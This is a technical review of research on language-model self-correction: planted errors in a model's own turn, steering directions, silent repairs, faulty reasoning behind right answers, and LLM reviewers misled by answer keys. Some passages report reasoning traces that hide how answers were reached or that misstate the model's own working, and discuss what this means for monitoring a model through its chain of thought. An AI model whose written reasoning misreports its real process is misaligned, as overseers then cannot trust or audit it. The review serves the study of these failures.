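### What the model represents

Tsui then looked for this difference in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He took the activations $h$ at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between the two positions over $N$ examples:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{own turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

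He calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. To test whether it matters, he subtracted a multiple of it at that one token, in one layer, while the error was in the model's own turn. On GSM8K-SC, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at strength 3 and to 31.4% at strength 5. Subtracting a random direction of the same size gave accuracies of 1.9% and 2.8%. At strength 5, the steering closed a little under half of the gap to the 65.2% the model reached when the error was in the user's message.

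The same direction, computed only on GSM8K-SC, also worked on the other two sets for Llama. For Qwen, it had no clear effect on SCLI5, where the blind spot started at only 18%. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting itself, as if the wrong answer had come from a user. This suggests that the direction has at least as much to do with whose turn it is as with who made the error.

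"Wait" seems to work differently from steering. It shifted the activations along this direction by only about 0.1 units in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, whereas steering needed two or three units to have much effect. So a model can start correcting itself in at least two ways, and Tsui leaves the way "Wait" works largely unexplained. "Wait" may act like adding "is" after an answer, which forced the model to keep writing and led it to retract more of its errors in Yang and Jia's experiments.

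### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% applies to planted errors. Tsui also took errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves, in mathematics and factual questions, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. (The blind-spot formula is useless here, because only errors that the model had left uncorrected were eligible.)

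When errors were presented as the user's, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of those planted in grade-school problems, but from only 9.9% of 274 errors of its own in one collection of mathematics problems and 4.3% of 138 in another. Difficulty explains part of the gap, since Llama's rate rose to 12.4% when Tsui left out the competition problems from the first collection. Even then, it failed to recover from about seven in eight of its own errors presented this way.

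Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, since a model may also fail to use that knowledge when the error comes from a user. But a model that solves the problem again may reach the right answer without detecting the error, so the true share could be lower or higher.

Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest an effect of similar size. When Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B reviewed their trivia answers in a new prompt, their accuracy gains equalled about 15% and 11% of their original errors. In small models, then, an unused ability to correct seems to explain a minority of real errors. Most would have remained even if the models had treated their own text as they treat a user's.

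### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a paper from July, claim to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes on. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the effect of a disturbance after $T$ tokens depends on a product of matrices:

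$$F_T = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

Each matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the activations at one token alters those at the next.

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out when $\rho$ is below 1 and can persist or grow when it is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the activations, $\kappa$, exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

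The theory assumes that no single step can amplify a disturbance without limit, that $F_T$ has a single largest eigenvalue, and that the activations at each token equal those at the previous token plus a smooth change. The last assumption does not describe transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer adds changes in this way from layer to layer at a single token, and it uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens.

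The argument also fits poorly with the experiment it is meant to explain. The proof treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's own turn as a disturbance of the activations, but Tsui inserted both as text, and the model read both in the same way. The proof also concludes that the model can correct an error where $\rho$ is below 1, because the disturbance fades. But fading could just as well mean that the model has forgotten the error without correcting it.

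Petrova and Vejsiu's threshold for "Wait" is inconsistent with their theory. In the theory, the blind spot occurs when $\rho$ is above 1, but the threshold is then negative, so every word would pass it. They call the threshold "vacuous" in this range. To match Tsui's result they use $\rho = 0.95$, but by their own theorem a model with that value has no blind spot to remove. In the proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must lie below the threshold, then conclude that it must lie above it.

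From their measurements, Petrova and Vejsiu estimate that $\rho$ is above 1 for ordinary models, with blind spots of 61% to 70%, and below 1 for models trained with reinforcement learning, with blind spots of 8% to 14%. These figures are hard to trust. Their main comparison gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four untreated models, which is exactly the average Tsui reports for 14 other models, but the rates they list for the four models average about 36%. Their account does not yet offer a credible explanation of Tsui's results.

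### Repair within a single response

The title of *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) seems to directly contradict the blind spot. The researchers had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered one detail, such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model continued from there as though it had written everything itself.

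In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was solving a problem that set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text used 1.5. The model calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and redid the calculation without being prompted with "Wait". The table gives the share of right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on the harder MATH-500.

| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, altered |
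|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| QwQ-32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues stress that ordinary models can sometimes recover from errors, and they conclude that training for reasoning amplifies an existing ability. But the two ordinary models of about 70 billion parameters still failed on more than half of the altered grade-school problems, nearly all of which they could otherwise solve. Tsui's results for the same models on GSM8K-SC are not very different. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the errors in its own turn. Qwen2.5 72B recovered from 58.0%, which is more than it did in Silver and colleagues'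 test. The two papers differ more in their points of comparison than in their findings, since a recovery rate of 40% is high if one expected none but low compared with the 88% seen when the error comes from a user.

Results for QwQ-32B Preview complicate the idea that models neglect errors in their own text. The model correctly answered 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when it continued an altered opening that it had written itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. In both cases, the opening appeared in QwQ's own turn. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ used its usual self-questioning style only when the preceding text was in that style. DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost equally well from both kinds of opening.

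### Five kinds of corrupted reasoning

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested newer models and more kinds of error. They gave 13 models the corrupted beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. For each kind of corruption, they used 100 problems and compared the results with those for the uncorrupted beginning.

| Corruption | Average accuracy, clean → corrupted | Largest drop, in points |
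|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 96.4% → 78.4% | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| A change of unit, such as minutes to seconds | 94.8% → 86.2% | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| A false equation ascribed to the problem's author | 96.4% → 93.5% | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 95.2% → 93.0% | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% → 97.4% | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

Wrong calculations reduced accuracy most in small models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, and in one case it accepted that 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error through to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy, and GPT 5.2 dropped from 99% to 92%. Being larger helped models far less with changes of unit, though those results need some caution because many questions don't say which unit the answer should have.

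An error can do harm even when the model doesn't adopt it. In one problem about squats, the corrupted text added that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use this equation, but it interpreted the problem to mean that the daily increase itself should grow, and answered 60 instead of the correct 45.

The large models' good scores do not show that the blind spot has gone, because the models evidently treated the text as something they had been given. Their replies refer to "the partial solution", and Gemini 3 Flash called the error in it a typo. This makes the setup closer to Tsui's test with the error in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same results in both studies when the error was supplied.

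| Experiment | Where the error was | Model | Right answers on grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui | User's message | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Partial solution to complete | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% |
| Tsui | Model's own turn | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% |
| Silver and colleagues | Model's own unfinished solution | Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% |
| Jia and Mu | One step of the model's own solution | Gemma 2 9B | 96.1% |

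The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. In both experiments the model had to continue from an altered version of its own reasoning, yet the smaller Gemma model recovered almost every time and the larger one, Gemma 2 27B, rarely did. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, but that can't explain much, since Gemma 2 27B normally solves 91% of the problems. The alterations probably matter more. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operator by rule, sometimes three quarters of the way through a solution, which left most of the correct working in view. Silver and colleagues had a strong model choose the alteration, which could also change the meaning of a phrase, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5".

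How often a model corrects an error also depends on the task. In Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma 2 9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they planted numerical errors in multistep arithmetic from the hardest set, it did so in 64.5% of cases. A single rate of self-correction for a model therefore means little unless we know where the error was, how it was made and how hard the problem was.

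### Learning from mistakes and corrections

People seldom publish a mistake followed by its correction, because they delete the mistake first. Tsui attributes the blind spot to this. In five collections of example replies used to train ordinary models, the median example contained none of the words he counted as signs of correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Part of that difference must come from length, since a long trace contains more of every common word.

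*Physics of Language Models* (2024) had already tested what happens when the training text does include corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they controlled everything the models had read. A program generated the problems and their solutions, and all sums used remainders after division by 23 to keep the arithmetic easy. The typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out everything it depended on.

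Models trained only on correct solutions already showed some sign of recognising when they had named a quantity they could not yet calculate. As soon as the model named a quantity, a probe could read from its activations whether that quantity was ready to calculate. The probe was about 99% accurate overall, but it detected about 60% of mistakes just after the model made them. Ye and colleagues used the probe to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence whenever it detected a mistake. This raised accuracy, but the model could only retry at random until it produced a better step.

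Training on corrections worked better. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the training solutions, each followed at once by an admission of the mistake and the right step. Even with a wrong step inserted before about half of the correct ones, the trained model rarely made errors and usually corrected those it made. It was also more accurate than a model trained on the same amount of error-free text. Within a reasonable range, adding more errors to the training text improved the results.

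One possible reason is that the inserted mistakes varied while the right step stayed the same. Suppose that half the time a wrong step comes first, and that it is equally likely to be any of ten. Each wrong step then has a 5% probability and the right one 50%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still choose correctly.

When a model had first learned only from error-free solutions, adjusting a small part of its parameters on corrections afterwards brought no significant improvement. Retraining all its parameters did help, given enough examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model easily learns to detect errors but has to learn early on how to correct them.

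Tsui's later result seems to conflict with that of Ye and colleagues. He trained a small part of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to solve his problems. Llama's original training text probably included corrections, unlike that of Ye and colleagues' models, so a little extra training could bring out a behaviour it had already learned.

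The 76.0% also somewhat overstates the improvement. On GSM8K-SC, Llama's accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, and that fall also reduces the calculated blind spot. Measured against the original 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would be 44% instead of 35%.

### Why rewards can teach a model not to revise

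Reinforcement learning can also train a model to correct itself, and it uses the model's own attempts rather than somebody else's mistakes. SCoRe, an early method of this kind, trains a model over several turns (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Any such method has to overcome a problem with the most obvious reward.

Suppose a model answers each question twice and earns a reward if the second answer is right. At first it gets 60% right, and when it revises, it repairs 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 15% of its right ones. Its final accuracy is

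$$0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.57$$

The model would have scored 0.60 if it had repeated its first answer every time, so training pushes it towards repeating itself. Its reward can still rise if its first answers improve, because it then copies them. Once it always copies, it produces no revisions for a reward to reinforce, so it can't learn to revise carefully, even though doing so would raise its score.

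Training by imitation can also teach a model to leave its errors standing. If the training examples are pairs of attempts that end in a correct answer, many will have a correct first answer and an identical second one, and the simplest rule that fits them is to change nothing. Rewarding only the improvement between attempts creates a different problem, because a model could then earn more reward by making its first answer worse. A workable method has to reward improvement and also keep first answers from getting worse.

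Petrova and Vejsiu describe two later methods. S²R (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to verify and to correct its answers. ReVISE (2025) trains a model to verify its own answers, but can become unstable and make them worse. Reasoning models learn within a single long response, where they can try several answers before committing to one. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average than that of the models they came from. On two of Tsui's three sets, the 70-billion-parameter version recovered slightly more often from errors in its own turn than from errors in the user's message.

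Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved first answers far more than later revision, and that training on more traces with corrections did not help their models correct errors they had made themselves. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model has learned to correct its own mistakes.

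## Can a model correct an error without saying so?

Most experiments with planted errors count a recovery whenever the final answer is right, whether or not the model mentions the error. Suppose a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. A model works out her earnings like this:

1. She uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs.
2. That leaves 16 − 6 = 10 eggs.
3. She earns 10 × 2 = 20 dollars.

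The model then gives 18 dollars as its final answer. This is right, because the farmer uses 7 eggs and has 9 to sell, but it doesn't follow from the model's steps. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model making the same false sum and giving the same two results.

There are three likely explanations for a recovery like this:

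- The model didn't use the error. It worked out the answer again from the question, and the false sum had no influence.
- The model repaired the error internally. It relied on the trace but replaced the 6 with a 7 when it computed the final answer.
- The model already knew the answer, perhaps because the question was in its training data.

A reader can't tell from the text which of these cases applies, but the difference matters. For example, if the model had already learned the answer, its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new question.

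### Stated and silent recoveries

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, compared stated and silent error corrections in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They took word problems that each model had solved with valid reasoning, changed a number in the solution, removed everything after it and let the model continue. They kept only errors that would produce a wrong answer if the model carried them through. People then classified the continuations, because the researchers could not get a language model to do it accurately.

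Researchers tried several ways to make an error easier to notice. In one experiment, they made the error larger by adding 101 to the number instead of 1. In another, they garbled ten characters in the text before the error to suggest that the text might contain other mistakes. They also told the models to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes.

| Change | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
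|---|---|---|---|
| Larger error | More stated, fewer silent | Slightly fewer stated, many more silent | Slightly more stated, many more silent |
| Garbled text | More stated, fewer silent | Slightly fewer stated, more silent | Slightly fewer stated, more silent |
| Instruction to fix mistakes | More stated | More stated | More stated |

Yee and colleagues conclude that stated and silent recoveries have different mechanisms, because the same change often affected the two differently. But a single process might explain GPT-4's results, if it detects errors and GPT-4 mentions only the more obvious ones. Each recovery is either stated or silent, so making an error larger would then turn some silent recoveries into stated ones. Claude 3 Opus's results are harder to explain this way, because it recovered from large errors more often but mentioned them slightly less.

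For GPT-4, the position of the error also mattered. Stated recoveries were most common when a number from the question had been changed, an error the model could correct by rereading the question. In one problem, for example, a vineyard produces 5 tons of grapes per acre, but the altered solution had 7. Stated recoveries were less common when the error was in a newly calculated number, and rarest when the solution had already repeated the wrong number. Silent recoveries varied less with position.

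### Traces that end at the wrong result

Phan and colleagues tested four reasoning models and scored the trace and the final answer separately. Three were Llama and Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The fourth was Qwen3-4B. For each question, the researchers had GPT-5 write some working that contained an arithmetic error, then placed that working at the start of the trace for the model to continue.

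On GSM8K, the three R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the reasoning trace still ended at a wrong result. They corrected the error within the trace in under 6% of cases. On the harder MATH-500 problems, these silent recoveries made up 41% to 59% of cases.

Qwen3-4B corrected far more errors within the trace, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It recovered silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%. Silent recovery is therefore not limited to the R1 models, but how often it happens depends heavily on the model. (The researchers sorted cases by whether the trace ended at the right result, so some of the corrections within the trace may also have gone unmentioned.)

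Phan and colleagues made a private set of new problems in the style of GSM8K to test whether the models had memorized the answers. The models still recovered silently. To test whether the models were answering without using the trace, the researchers hid the question in one experiment and made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. Silent recoveries continued in both.

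Hiding the question is the more informative test. A model that can't see the question has to take its numbers from the trace, so it can't have recovered by solving the original problem afresh. At least some of the recoveries must therefore be repairs. But the final answer is a passage of text, and a model summarising its working there could simply redo the sum and write 3 + 4 = 7. Such a repair would be silent only in that the model never mentions the 6 it replaced.

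Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal signal. They collected pairs of runs on 1,000 questions. In one run of each pair the model silently recovered from a planted error, and in the other the trace was correct and unaltered. For each run, they averaged the activations over the text of the final answer. They call the average difference between the two kinds of run a critique vector. Tsui calculated his conversational-role direction in much the same way.

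A probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. This is weak evidence of a correction mechanism, because the probe could have detected the effect of a false sum in the text. The researchers reply that activations also differed between runs that recovered and runs that did not, although both had corrupted traces. But those runs ended in different answers, which would change the average activations anyway.

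The steering results are more convincing. With the logit lens, the vector mapped to words such as "Wait", "however" and "wrongly". Adding the vector to the activations improved the models' error detection in other mathematical solutions by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it made them worse. In a test with planted GSM8K errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and slightly above 50% with it subtracted. The vector therefore has some causal influence on whether the models catch errors.

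The effect on ordinary problems was small and less consistent. Adding the vector raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.3% to 95.0%, but slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B's unsteered accuracy on GSM8K was 57.7% in this test, compared with about 96% elsewhere in the paper, so its apparent improvement to 62.9% is hard to interpret.

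Silent recovery was also rare when nobody had planted an error. This table shows the results for unaltered GSM8K traces. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Model | Trace ended at a wrong result | Of all traces, wrong result but right final answer | Share of wrong results recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% |
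| R1, 14 billion parameters | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1, 32 billion parameters | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |

These recovery rates are probably lower than the 55% to 78% for planted errors because a planted error can be in a step the model is able to do correctly. If the error is in the sum of 3 and 4, for example, a model that can add them will get 7 whenever it redoes the sum. When a model makes an error itself, whatever made the problem difficult is usually still there when it writes the final answer.

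### Easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu's experiment with altered steps shows the effect of difficulty more clearly. This table divides Gemma 2 9B's recoveries into silent and stated ones on GSM8K, general knowledge (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Task | Silent bypass | Stated correction | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
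| BBH | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The type of error also differed between GSM8K and the other tasks, but that doesn't explain the pattern. The same five kinds of altered text did more damage on BBH than on MMLU. Within MMLU, the model carried through 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

The division between silent and stated recoveries is much less certain. The silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave the classifying model. Two people who independently labelled 500 responses agreed with each other on 97.4%, but their final labels matched the classifying model's original labels on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were responses that the model had labelled as stated corrections and both people considered silent. The table therefore probably understates how often Gemma recovered silently on the harder tasks.

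Jia and Mu argue that this is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. They say that on easy tasks the model ignores its written steps, so the steps reveal little, and on hard tasks it follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. The experiment doesn't fully support the first claim, because Gemma could still use the question and the unaltered steps, and ignoring one false number doesn't show that it ignored everything else.

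They also tried to change the outcome by steering, but adding a single direction from their probe did not reliably turn one kind of outcome into another across 11,556 responses. With eight directions, the strongest steering changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had carried the error through. This is consistent with the success of the critique vector, which made models better at catching errors but did not have to control whether they mentioned those errors.

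### When a model copies the answer line

Worked solutions to GSM8K problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that this line confounds many studies of corrupted reasoning. If researchers alter the end of a solution and accuracy falls, the model may seem to depend on the last steps when it is only copying the altered answer.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete solutions with errors in the last third. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions included an answer line. When that line was removed but the reasoning kept, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

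In another test, the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Small models therefore often follow a stated answer even when the steps above it support a different one.

This objection applies less to the studies of silent recovery. Yee and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, cut off the solution after the error, which usually left no final answer to copy. The traces in Phan and colleagues' experiment ended with a wrong answer, but a model that copied it would have answered wrongly. Copying could have made silent recovery look rarer, but it can't explain the recoveries that occurred.

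Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output differ in how often they recover from errors, and the difference still needs explaining. Garcia's 7-billion-parameter model was right at most 2% of the time when the answer line was wrong, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Phan and colleagues tested recovered from most planted errors on GSM8K. One possible reason is that the second model had written most of its trace itself and could work through the problem again in its final answer.

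### Faulty reasoning behind right answers

Experiments with planted errors can't measure how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning in ordinary use. Estimates from unaltered responses range from about 1% to 69%, largely because researchers count different things.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided 1,260 responses from five models into steps and used language models to mark which earlier steps each one drew on. Another language model judged whether the steps in mathematics and science problems were correct. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not feed into a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one.

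A reviewer who rejected every trace with a wrong step would reject many sound answers. Checking whether the answer depends on that step makes more sense, but it is hard to automate. The best language model scored 0.646 out of 1 at identifying links between steps, and any link it misses can make an error look unused. A step that is unused in the text may also still have affected the model. Lee and colleagues measured how much each step influenced later ones inside the model, and found that this predicted the links little better than the distance between steps did.

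Their analysis also shows that much open correction happens before the final answer. Models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about 6 times. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the new step was correct 84% of the time, but the old one had already been correct 64% of the time, so a stated correction does not prove that there was an error.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, studied how models reason when they must answer questions from supplied passages. They called a step unfaithful if the passages did not support it, either directly or by valid deduction. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

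An unfaithful step in this sense can be true, because a model may include a fact from its training that the passages don't mention. That fact would also help it reach the right answer, but including it is still a problem for someone who asked for an answer based only on a contract or a medical record. The figure also doesn't estimate how typical responses would fare, because Pham and colleagues chose 437 test cases that were difficult to judge. They favoured responses on which three language models had disagreed, and had people label them.

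The highest estimate comes from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and questions that require several facts. Three language models scored each reasoning step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani classified the reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this standard, 50% to 69% of each model's right answers had flawed reasoning.

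In one example, two errors cancel out. To find 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15. It gives the product as 12, which is the right answer to the question, although 80 × 0.2 is 16.

But the cutoff treats short and long responses differently. One wrong step among four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, while one among six gives 0.83, which doesn't. A low score also doesn't mean that the answer depended on the wrong steps. Advani trained a small classifier to identify flawed reasoning quickly, and it did well on new responses. But it had learned to predict the language models' scores, so it would repeat any systematic mistakes in them.

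*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Physicists and language models separately looked for the first false claim in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error.

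Most of the 24 errors did not undermine the answer. Eight were in approaches the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation or algebra mistakes that did not affect the result. Only two solutions had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

One of those two questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but it argued that this happens because the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. In the other question, the model had to count values below 14 and wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

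In Yeadon and colleagues' study, 24 solutions had the right answer despite containing an error. These were 22% of the 107 solutions with an error and 16% of the 154 with the right answer. The first percentage can be compared with the 49.5% for questions about supplied passages, and the second with the 50% to 69% for small models.

| Study | Share measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Wrong steps that lead to a wrong answer | 14.4% |
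| Pham and colleagues | Responses with an unsupported step that end at the right answer | 49.5% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Solutions with a false claim that end at the right answer | 22% |
| Advani | Right answers with a low average step score | 50–69% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Right answers with a false claim | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Right answers with a substantive failure in the argument | 1% |

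The remaining differences between comparable figures could come from the models, the questions or what counted as a fault. The 1% is only two solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 right answers that contained errors. Even so, the result suggests that strong models' right answers contain false statements far more often than they depend on a failed argument, at least in written solutions to physics problems.

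Reading a single response may not be enough to find a fault. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these wrong responses, it argued that the comparison was not meaningful for places so far apart.

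The reasoning for the first question looks fine by itself, so a reviewer would suspect that the model favoured "no" only after seeing the reversed question. Arcuschin and colleagues found this pattern in 13.49% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. They concede that reversing the question may instead change which facts a model recalls. They also found models using illogical steps to reach correct answers to hard mathematics problems. Their written reasoning did not mention the gap, even though the same models labelled those steps illogical when asked separately.

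### Reviewers who know the right answer

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to check the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. Having the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed.

Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share reviewers caught rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share caught fell by 8 points, though with so few solutions this could be chance. A program that only compared the final answer with the reference would have scored 88.8%, higher than the reviewers' average, but would have missed all 24 of these solutions.

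Being told that a wrong answer is correct can even make a reviewer overlook an error it had already found. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the reviewers that those answers were correct. In 177 cases, the reviewer had previously identified the exact step where the first error occurred. It accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when told the wrong answer was correct, compared with 2 when given the true answer. When the reviewers received a false reference answer for a sound solution, they were 58 percentage points more likely to flag it, and they usually blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

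Real answer keys can cause the same problem. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer they judged wrong or physically unsound.

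## When does a corrected error come back?

Scoring only final answers also misses masked errors, which a model corrects during the test but makes again when it can't reconsider. An evaluator can look for these errors by asking the model each question twice, once with the chance to reconsider and once without, and counting the questions it gets right only when it has that chance.

Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong when it can correct itself and 40% wrong when it can't. If 30% of real use leaves no room for correction, the error rate in use is

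$$0.70 \times 5\% + 0.30 \times 40\% = 15.5\%$$

That is about three times the rate the usual test would show. In general, if $e_1$ is the error rate with correction, $e_0$ the rate without it and $u$ the share of use without it, the overall error rate is

$$e = e_1 + u\,(e_0 - e_1)$$

A large gap between the two rates does little harm if almost everyone lets the model reconsider its answers. The 30% here is invented, and a company would have to get the real share from its own usage records.

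The gap between the error counts with and without correction can be smaller than the number of masked errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the model in the example gets 50 wrong with correction and 400 without. If the 50 are among the 400, correction masks 350 errors. But if the 50 are all questions where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, correction masks all 400. An evaluator therefore has to compare the answers question by question.

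A model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next purely by chance, which complicates the comparison. Repeating the first run under identical conditions shows how many such differences to expect.

### Answering early

Kang and colleagues in effect ran this test when they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first complete answer, which more than doubled its error rate on MATH-500. Removing the whole trace can raise the error rate far more. On letter counting in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong less than 1% of the time with reasoning, but its most common direct answer was wrong for 44% of the questions. If it answered 30% of questions without reasoning, its overall error rate on this task would be about 14%, so the invented example is plausible for an unfavourable task.

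A prompt can have a similar effect by asking for the answer before the explanation, because the explanation then can't influence the answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) uses a strict version of this prompt, with templates that require the reply to open with "Answer:" and a number, followed by the reasoning.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured how much the order of choice and explanation matters in survey questions about affordable housing. Three models answered the same 90 sets of questions with a choice alone, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with the explanation first. The table shows how often each model's choices matched those it made without an explanation.

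| Model | Choice first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Asking Qwen and Gemma to explain before choosing often changed their choices, while asking them to explain afterwards made almost no difference. Phi-4 changed about a fifth of its choices even when the explanation came afterwards. Either the request affected its choices or they were unstable anyway. These survey questions have no right answers, so the figures don't show whether explaining first makes a model more accurate.

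Other work does suggest a loss of accuracy. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of a puzzle called the car wash problem, found that a structured reasoning prompt lost its benefit when the model had to state its conclusion first.

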